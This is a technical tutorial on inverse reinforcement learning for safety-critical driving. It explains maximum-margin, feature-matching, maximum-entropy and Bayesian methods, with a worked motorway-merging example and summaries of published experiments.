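# Inferring Reward Functions from Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Autonomy

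## The problem of working out an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world, or to each action in a state, assuming that the agent seeks a high total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer supplies the reward function and a machine learns by trial and error how to collect a lot of reward. Researchers have used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres, predict taxi drivers' routes and anticipate how pedestrians will move. Much of the work concerns cars, where a wrong inference can injure someone.

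Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with the example of a car joining a congested motorway. The car must merge ahead of or behind one already in the lane, and whether it can do so safely depends on whether the other driver brakes, carries on or speeds up. The other driver does not signal which they will do, but an engineer can try to learn from recordings of real merges how much a typical driver cares about speed and how much about safety.

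### Markov decision processes and Boltzmann rationality

Most IRL methods describe the observed agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts:

M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩

S is the set of states, and A is the set of actions. In driving, a state might contain the positions and speeds of the nearby cars. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

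A policy is the agent's rule for acting:

π(a | s) = the probability that the agent takes action a in state s

The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

Vπ(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting at s₀ = s and following π

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy beats, whatever the starting state. The Q-value applies the same idea to a single action:

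Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of s′ under an optimal policy. The Q-value is the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Braking for a merging car earns little immediate reward because it delays the driver, but it can have the highest Q-value because it keeps the driver out of low-value states.

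People do not reliably take the action with the highest Q-value. The usual way to allow for this is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum over all available actions b

The coefficient β expresses how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows, its probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. At β = 1, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action as one whose Q-value is one unit lower. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) use α for this coefficient, while economists divide the Q-values by a scale σ instead and often use β for the discount factor.

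Economists arrived at a formula of the same form from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, explain that in the economic version a person always takes the best option, but the choices look random because an outsider cannot see everything that affects them. Work on IRL more often attributes the randomness to the agent, as error or as a built-in preference for varying its actions. The algebra is nearly the same, but the difference in interpretation matters to an engineer deciding whether to imitate a driver who barges past a merging car, since the driver either made a mistake or had a reason that the camera did not capture.

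### From behaviour back to reward

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early form of the problem, inverse optimal control, which involves finding the cost that a given controller minimises. He solved it for systems with a single input. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses if those matter, and a model of the environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set the problem in MDPs and gave the first algorithms for it. They wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents objectives to pursue.

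Behaviour cloning learns a policy without inferring a reward. It fits the policy as one would fit any other classifier, with each recorded state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label. ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle in 1989, is the classic success. The method's advantages are that it needs neither a model of the environment nor the assumption that the demonstrator is rational. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a current textbook, covers it alongside IRL as a form of imitation learning.

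The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound. A cloned policy that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path reaches states that no demonstrator visited, has nothing to copy there, and drifts further. The other weakness is that a cloned policy transfers poorly to new conditions. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a small change in the environment may make a copied policy useless, while the agent's preferences stay the same and a planner can work out new behaviour from them. Rawat and Rust give an economic parallel. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom varied the tax, so there is no record of how Danes behave under a low one. Economists inferred car owners' preferences from behaviour under the high tax and then computed what those preferences implied at other rates, which they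 could not have done from a summary of past behaviour.

The argument only works if the inference has separated the preferences from the surroundings. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward inferred from city driving may reflect features of city traffic as well as what drivers want. A self-driving car using that reward may do well in the city and fail in the countryside, just as a clone might.

### Why engineers do not simply write the reward down

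Driving has been the standard example of a task whose reward is hard to specify since at least Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The relevant factors are easy to name. Abbeel and Ng's encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists speed, following distance, lane preference, frequency of lane changes and distance from the kerb. It is harder to decide how much each factor should count against the others. For the motorway merge, Arora and Doshi try +1 for any action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together near the junction and −1 for any action that moves them further apart. This reward captures speed-matching but ignores whether the merging car leaves a safe gap to the cars in front and behind, and each term added to fix such an omission brings another weight to tune.

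Published reward functions for autonomous driving are often badly designed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could compute whether the reward function ranked crashing halfway to the destination above never leaving the parking space. Seven of the nine ranked the crash higher. They then calculated the crash risk at which each reward function would score driving and staying parked equally, and converted it into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world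 standards, and all nine came from research projects rather than products.

Part of the problem is that designers reward rules of thumb instead of outcomes, as they clearly did in 13 of the 19 publications. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, can discourage a car from moving over when the car ahead swerves. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained car's driving looked satisfactory. A reasonable defence of the lenient crash penalties is that a severe one can teach a car that is still learning never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, as long as the true reward includes the correct penalty.

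Later work repeats these complaints. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that what counts as good driving depends on region, weather and type of road. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects to the habit of adding every consideration into a single number, because this loses their order of priority. Inferring the reward from behaviour does not solve this problem, since most IRL methods also return a single number per state or action. That number is often a weighted sum, and a person still has to choose what goes into it unless a neural network does.

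Hand-written rewards can work. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving planner with a reward based on little more than the share of the route completed. Infractions either ended the run or scaled the reward down. The planner clearly beat reinforcement learners with more elaborate rewards on a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, and with small changes it was the best learned planner on nuPlan, another driving benchmark. It had privileged information about its surroundings, so the results don't account for perception errors. Even so, they weaken the claim that a self-driving car must get its objective from demonstrations. The car would still need to know what other drivers want, because engineers can't write those drivers' rewards.

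### A driver meets a merging car

The merge reduces to an example small enough to work by hand. A driver in the motorway lane meets a car coming off the ramp and can Yield, Hold speed or Push ahead. Each action has a score for progress and a score for closeness to the other car, and the driver's reward is

R = progress − w × closeness

The weight w is the amount of progress the driver would give up to avoid one unit of closeness. The encounter ends after a single choice, so each Q-value equals the reward. The driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, which leaves w as the only unknown. In ten recorded encounters, drivers yielded six times, held three times and pushed once.

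| Action | Progress | Closeness | Reward | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Hold | 2 | 1 | 2 − w | 3 |
| Push | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3w | 1 |

If drivers do not mind closeness at all, w = 0 and the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3. The Boltzmann formula then gives probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%, so these drivers would push in about two encounters out of three. The recorded drivers pushed in one out of ten, so a positive w fits them better. The inference problem is to estimate how large w is and how uncertain that estimate is.

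Even this toy example makes assumptions that could be false. Perfectly optimal drivers who shared one value of w would have made the same choice all ten times, barring ties, so the mixture in the table must come from noise or differences among drivers. The example assumes noise, but nine considerate drivers and one aggressive one could have produced the same table.

### Two uses for an inferred reward

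An engineer can use an inferred reward as a machine's own objective or to predict someone else's behaviour. The helicopter is the best-known example of the first use. Researchers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then trained the aircraft on the result. The merging car is an example of the second use, since it keeps its own objective and uses the inferred w only to predict what the driver in the lane will do.

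These uses require treating the same estimate differently. A predictor should reproduce people's habits, including the one time in ten that they choose Push, because the merging car must be ready for it. When the estimate serves as the machine's own objective, the engineer would normally drop the randomness and have the machine take the best-scoring action, so that it doesn't push in a tenth of the time just because people do.

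If the estimate of w is too low, a car that adopts it as an objective will systematically crowd other road users, because its planner searches for whatever scores best under the reward it has, including any errors in that reward. Watching more traffic does not expose the fault, since the car's behaviour scores well on the only measure available to it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proposed one way to measure this kind of harm, which is to count the tasks in which a machine surprises the person it acts for by choosing worse than that person would have. In this set-up, the person gives a new demonstration after each surprise, so a human has to notice the failure before the machine can improve.

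A car that used the same low w only for prediction would predict that other drivers would push ahead more often than they did. It would wait unnecessarily for gaps, which is mostly a nuisance, though stopping at the end of a short ramp has its own risks. A w that is too high is more dangerous for prediction, because the merging car may pull out in front of a driver it wrongly predicts will yield. However, the car can quickly check its prediction by observing whether the other car slows down, and can revise its estimate if it has left itself enough room.

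### Why behaviour alone is not enough

If the reward is zero for every action in every state, then every policy has the value 0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + … = 0. Every policy is therefore optimal, including always yielding, always pushing ahead, and tossing a coin to decide. An algorithm that looks only for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal may return this one, whatever the behaviour. The same is true of any other constant reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

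Inferring a reward function from behaviour always requires an extra assumption to narrow the set of candidates. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. The merging example uses two assumptions. It fixes the form of the reward, with progress at a weight of one, so no value of w makes all three actions equally rewarding. It also assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which a zero reward would give each action a probability of one third, a poor match for the observed counts of six, three and one. But Boltzmann rationality introduces another ambiguity, because doubling every reward changes the probabilities exactly as doubling β does. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a driver who cares a great deal from one who chooses very consistently, so the example sets β to 1.

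Such assumptions can be wrong, and the errors may not show in the data. Much of the safety case depends on how strongly these errors affect the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the question of whether a mostly accurate model of how the demonstrator chooses yields a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward.

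Testing is also difficult, because a human driver's true w is unknown. Arora and Doshi consider several measures. Comparing the inferred reward directly with the true one is of little use, since different rewards can lead to identical behaviour. Counting the states in which the policies the two rewards produce disagree can mislead, because one disagreement at a critical moment may matter more than all the others. They settle on the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward, which still requires knowing that reward.

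The evidence ranges from controlled to realistic, starting with mathematical results, which establish what even unlimited data could reveal if their assumptions held. In simulation, the experimenter writes the demonstrator's reward and can compute the error in the inferred reward exactly, but the demonstrator is often a program that obeys the assumed model of choice. Experiments with people use human demonstrators, who can get bored or confused, usually in tasks where nobody can get hurt. Recorded traffic contains real drivers with something at stake, but they cannot react to a car that was not there. Tests on public roads include those reactions, but the outcome depends on the safety driver, any separate safety filter and the rest of the car's software as well as the inferred reward.

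## Finding one reward: margins, feature matching and maximum entropy

Many rewards fit any recorded behaviour, so a method that returns a single reward needs a rule for choosing it. The proposed rules differ most in how they treat demonstrators who make mistakes.

### The rewards that make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case, in which the engineer has the demonstrator's complete policy and that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, so R is a list of numbers, one per state. Let a₁ stand for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state. P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ is the matrix for another action a. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads:

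V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when switching to another action for one step never leads to a better state on average, so P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for every action. Substituting for V gives the condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

The rewards that satisfy these inequalities make up the feasible reward set. In the merging example the rewards depend on the action, but the same comparison works. If every driver yielded, Yield would have to score at least as high as Hold (1 ≥ 2 − w) and Push (1 ≥ 3 − 3w), so the feasible set would be w ≥ 1.

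To choose one reward from the set, Ng and Russell solve a linear programme:

maximise Σ (smallest gap over the other actions) − λ Σ |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax

Both sums run over the states. The gap is the left-hand side of the inequality, so the first term favours rewards that clearly separate the demonstrated action from the next best. The second term, weighted by a λ that the engineer chooses, favours rewards that are zero in most states and can be interpreted in Bayesian terms as a Laplace prior. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that other reasonable criteria would also have worked.

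In the merging example, if every driver yields, the gap between Yield and Hold is w − 1, which grows without limit as w increases. The programme sets w to the engineer's cap if λ is below 1, and to 1, where Yield and Hold tie, if λ is above 1. The drivers' behaviour shows only that w is at least 1, so the value chosen depends on how the engineer sets λ and the cap.

An engineer must usually estimate the transition probabilities too. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows that estimating them is harmless if some reward makes the demonstrated policy strictly better than every alternative and there is enough data. The number of samples required for this guarantee grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If the best available reward only makes the demonstrated policy tie with an alternative, the slightest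 estimation error can leave no non-zero reward that fits.

The method fails on the ten recorded encounters. Yield is optimal only if w is at least 1, and Push only if w is at most ½, so no value of w makes both optimal.

### Matching features instead of recovering the reward

Engineers rarely have a complete policy to work from. For recorded trajectories, Ng and Russell proposed a loop that guesses a reward, finds the best policy under it, and then revises the reward so that the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far. Abbeel and Ng turned this loop into a method with a performance guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1:

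R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The value of a policy then depends only on its feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature:

value of π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Averaging over the demonstrations gives an estimate of μ_E, the demonstrator's own feature expectations. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
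2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats the best policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add its feature expectations to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is equivalent to finding the widest gap between two groups of points, so standard support vector machine software can solve it. A simpler version replaces this step with a geometric projection. When the loop stops, the engineer can inspect the policies and choose one, or mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run. At least one such mixture has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's.

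The guarantee follows in one line. If w* is the demonstrator's true weight vector, with absolute weights summing to at most 1, then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

A policy that matches the demonstrator's features earns nearly the same total reward as the demonstrator under every reward function the features can express, including the true one. This holds whatever weights the algorithm found, even if they do not recover the true reward function.

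The argument depends on the feature list. If real drivers also care about something the engineer left out, such as room for cyclists, the learned policy can match every listed average and still crowd cyclists. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the reward formula, but that is little comfort if the missing term is a serious collision. The guarantee also covers only average totals in the modelled environment, and it requires enough demonstrations to estimate μ_E. Their formula for a sufficient number is

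m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 15 features, a 5% chance of failure and a permitted shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible total, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. It is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may do. On a simulated 128-by-128 grid, Abbeel and Ng's method approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations, while copying the demonstrator's actions directly took far more.

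### Five driving styles on a simulated motorway

Abbeel and Ng also tried the method on driving. Their simulated car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or onto either verge. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane position and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The algorithm then ran for 30 rounds, after which someone chose a policy by inspection.

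| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

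The learned policies reproduced all five styles, and most of the weights make sense. The exception is the last row, where the demonstrator was indifferent to collisions but the inferred reward slightly favours them, presumably because the car kept hitting things. The guarantee allows this because it concerns the policy's performance and does not constrain the weights.

The first row matters more for safety. The careful demonstrator never hit anything, but the learned policy spent about one time step in 10,000 in collision, or a tenth of a second in every 17 minutes. A gap that small is easily within tolerance when the measure is an average over features, but on a real road it would mean a crash. The experiment also had no true reward to score the policy against, so the evidence of success is that the driving looked right and the feature averages were close.

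### Margins between whole routes

Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, developed for off-road robots, compares entire routes. A demonstrated route must outscore every alternative, and the required margin grows with how much the alternative differs from the demonstration:

w·f(demonstrated) + ζ ≥ w·f(alternative) + L(alternative)

Here f adds up the features along a route, L measures how much a route differs from the demonstration, and the slack ζ allows violations of the margin with a penalty. At each step, an ordinary route planner finds the alternative that most violates the margin. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstrated route and away from those of the planner's route. Because the planner is a separate component, the method can use fast search algorithms on large maps. In one test, a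 demonstration that kept to the road and another that stayed out of sight produced appropriately different routes across terrain absent from the training data.

The slack lets the method run on imperfect demonstrations without explaining their imperfections. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue that the method performs poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They expect this to happen often because people make mistakes and planners model only part of what people respond to.

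### Maximum entropy

Feature matching is also ambiguous, because many policies can share the same feature averages. In the merging example, drivers who yield 40% of the time and hold 60% have a mean closeness of 0.6. Drivers who yield 80% of the time and push 20% have the same mean, although their behaviour is much more alarming to other drivers. Ziebart and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing the most random distribution that matches the averages, reasoning that any other choice would assume a preference without evidence.

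Entropy measures this randomness. If P(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ, f(τ) is its feature total and f̃ is the average feature total in the demonstrations, the problem is:

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier, here w for the features and η for the total probability, and to set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

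−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + η = 0

Rearranging, and choosing η so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

P(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ))

The multipliers have become reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. The remaining task is to find the w that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is w·f̃ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

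f̃ − Σ P(τ | w) f(τ)

which is the observed features minus the expected ones. If the demonstrators drove faster than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on speed. When the actions have predictable results, the log-likelihood has no false peaks, so small steps along the gradient lead to the best fit. There the features match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over. Gammelli and colleagues describe the method as finding a distribution over reward functions, which invites confusion with Bayesian methods. The distribution is over trajectories, and the fit yields one set of weights.

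Computing the expected features by listing every trajectory is impractical, since three actions and 20 decisions give about 3.5 billion trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues use two sweeps instead. The backward sweep starts from the end and computes the total exponentiated reward of all paths that could follow each state. Each action's probability is its share of that total. The forward sweep starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute how often the agent visits each state. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the expected feature totals, and the algorithm then adjusts w and repeats.

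Each repetition takes about as much computation as solving the MDP once, and Arora and Doshi identify this as the main computational burden of IRL in general. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. For example, four cars, each with ten possible positions and ten possible speeds, produce 100 million states.

### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

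Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states, each a stretch of road, and represented every route by 22 features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They discarded about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, circular or noisy, and fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest. They then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from each trip's start and destination.

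One competing model applied Boltzmann rationality at each junction, using the Q-values of the optimal policy. Its route probabilities differ from those of maximum entropy when some routes share a beginning. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them start along the same road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The junction-by-junction model splits the first choice evenly, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each.

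| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best on both measures, and on a geometric average it assigned the recorded routes about 2.9 times the probability that the junction model did. The gains in route matching are smaller. A planner that simply chose the fastest route was only 6.4 percentage points behind on shared distance, and the best model still missed a substantial part of the route on nearly half the trips. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used the same kind of data to predict a driver's next turn and to guess the destination partway through a trip. Errors at these rates are tolerable in a navigation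 system, where a wrong guess about a taxi's route hurts nobody, but a car merging into traffic has much less room for error.

### When actions have uncertain results

The road network was deterministic, so a driver who turned left always ended up on the road to the left. When transitions are random, the 2008 method multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its chance events. This approximation assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour, and it can be badly wrong.

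Suppose a driver can either wait, for a certain reward of 1, or go for a gap. Half the time the gap stays open and the reward is 3, and half the time it closes and the reward is −3. Going for the gap is worth 0 on average, so a sensible driver usually waits. The 2008 formula gives waiting a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the gap a weight of ½e³ + ½e⁻³ ≈ 10.1, so it predicts that the driver will go for the gap 79% of the time. The good outcome accounts for almost all of the gap's weight, as though the driver could choose whether the gap stays open.

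Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the fault to maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory. This entropy is the sum of the randomness in the agent's choices and in the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results, whether or not the agent likes risk.

The correction is to count only the randomness of the choices. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, maximise the entropy of each action given what the agent has seen up to that moment. The word "causal" refers to this restriction, since events that have not happened yet cannot influence a decision. The solution keeps the usual equation for the Q-value but softens the value of a state and the choice of action:

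V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), with the sum over actions

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Replacing the log-sum-exp in the first line with a maximum would give ordinary optimal planning. Q now takes a plain average over chance outcomes, so the gap has a Q-value of 0 and the model predicts that the driver will take it 27% of the time. The gradient is still observed minus expected features, and the two methods agree when the environment is deterministic.

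The difference affects the inferred reward as well as the prediction. If real drivers took the gap 27% of the time, the 2008 formula could fit that rate only by lowering the inferred rewards of trying. That can inflate the weight on closeness, the kind of error that leads a merging car to pull out in front of a driver who will not yield.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the corrected method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five short flights by adding noise to a controller designed for hovering, inferred a cost function from them, and computed the best controller for that cost. This controller did at least as well as the noisy flights on the true cost, and often better. A controller from maximum-margin planning did poorly, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The test favoured the new method, since the demonstrator was a good controller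 with random errors. Researchers still build on the principle. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, extends it to very large populations of interacting agents.

### Solving the merging example

The merging encounter ends after one choice, so all versions of maximum entropy reduce to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. In ten encounters, drivers held three times (closeness 1) and pushed once (closeness 3), so the observed mean closeness is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 0.6. Because w enters the reward with a minus sign, the gradient is the expected closeness minus the observed closeness.

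At w = 0, the probabilities of Hold and Push are 0.245 and 0.665, which gives an expected closeness of 0.245 + 3 × 0.665 = 2.24. The gradient is 2.24 − 0.6 = 1.64. With a step size of 0.75, the new estimate is w = 0 + 0.75 × 1.64 = 1.23.

At w = 1.23, the rewards for Yield, Hold and Push are 1, 0.77 and −0.69. Their exponentials are 2.72, 2.16 and 0.50, which sum to 5.38, so the expected closeness is (2.16 + 3 × 0.50)/5.38 ≈ 0.68. The gradient has shrunk to 0.08, and the second step moves w to 1.29. Further steps bring w to about 1.34, where expected and observed closeness agree.

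| w | Yield | Hold | Push | Expected closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 2.24 |
| 1.23 | 51% | 40% | 9% | 0.68 |
| 1.29 | 53% | 39% | 8% | 0.64 |
| 1.34 | 54% | 39% | 7% | 0.60 |
| Recorded | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.60 |

The last fitted row predicts other drivers fairly well, though it understates how often they push. A car that used w = 1.34 as its own objective and always took the best-scoring action would yield every time. The feature-matching guarantee covers the noisy policy, so it would not apply to this car, whose mean closeness would be 0 instead of 0.6.

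The fit is imperfect because the example fixes the weight on progress at 1. If that weight is fitted too, the model reproduces the recorded percentages exactly, with a weight of about −0.29 on progress and a penalty of about 0.41 on closeness. The negative weight implausibly means that drivers prefer to make less progress. The ten encounters are only 1.2 times as probable under this reward as under the sensible one, which fixes the weight at 1, so the data barely distinguish the two.

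More data would narrow the estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with linear rewards the squared error in the weights is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations. But their error measure largely discounts changes in the weights that hardly affect predicted behaviour in the demonstrated setting, and these changes can matter a lot in other settings. For example, both merging rewards favour yielding when another car is present, but on an empty road, where closeness is zero whatever the driver does, the first favours the fastest option and the second the slowest.

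## Finding a distribution over rewards: Bayesian inference

Two different rewards fit the ten merging encounters almost equally well, and a method that returns a single reward has to discard one of them. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead gives every candidate reward a probability. An engineer can use the resulting distribution to see how well the demonstrations determine each part of the reward.

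### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The calculation needs two ingredients. The prior P(R) says how plausible each reward is before anyone looks at the demonstrations D. The likelihood P(D | R) says how probable those demonstrations would be if R were the demonstrator's reward. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is pursuing reward rather than exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. Each choice then depends only on the current state, so the probabilities of the separate choices multiply:

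P(D | R) = Π [ exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)) ]

The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs and the sum over the available actions b. Q* is the Q-value under the optimal policy for R. This is the Boltzmann formula again. The formula allows for errors by the demonstrator at every step, yet it values each action as if the demonstrator would act perfectly from the next step on. Maximum causal entropy avoids this inconsistency by using softened values. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call the exponential form ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the 2007 method.

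An engineer can use the prior to encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows only the range of the rewards. A Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero suits problems in which most states have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends suits problems with a few valuable goals. These priors treat each state separately, but a prior can also link states. In simulated adventure games, for example, states that differ only in whether a door is locked are similar once the player has the treasure, because the door no longer matters. A prior that gave similar states similar rewards recovered the true rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

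### Two hypotheses about a merging driver

Suppose the engineer considers only two values for the weight on closeness, w = 1 and w = 2, and thinks them equally likely at first. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives these probabilities:

| Choice | If w = 1 | If w = 2 | Effect on the odds of w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 42% | 72% | × 1.71 |
| Hold | 42% | 27% | × 0.63 |
| Push | 16% | 1.3% | × 0.085 |

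The last column divides the second probability by the first. The odds of the cautious hypothesis, w = 2, start at 1. Six yields and three holds multiply them by 1.71⁶ × 0.63³, or about 6.2, so the hypothesis has probability 6.2/7.2 ≈ 0.86. The tenth driver pushes ahead, which lowers the odds to 6.2 × 0.085 ≈ 0.52 and the probability to about 0.34.

A single push outweighs four yields, because drivers with w = 2 would push only about once in 76 encounters. An engineer who stopped recording after nine encounters would have been fairly confident that drivers are cautious. Overestimating caution is the more dangerous mistake for a merging car that uses the estimate to predict other drivers. The prior also matters with so few encounters. If the engineer had started out 90% sure that w = 2, the probability of w = 2 would still have been 0.83 after all ten encounters.

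The push affects the result this much only because of the assumed noise model. The next table repeats the calculation with other values of β, and with a model in which drivers follow the Boltzmann formula at β = 1 but choose at random in one in 20 encounters, perhaps because they did not see the other car.

| Noise model | Probability of w = 2 before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
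| β = 1 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| β = 2 | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| β = 1, with 5% random choices | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The same ten encounters can therefore make the cautious hypothesis likely, doubtful or almost impossible. More data does not necessarily settle the matter. With 100 encounters in the same proportions, the probability of w = 2 is 0.2% under the plain Boltzmann model at β = 1 and 65% under the model with occasional random choices. Both posteriors become more confident, but they move in opposite directions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds more generally that IRL can be highly sensitive to a wrong model of the demonstrator.

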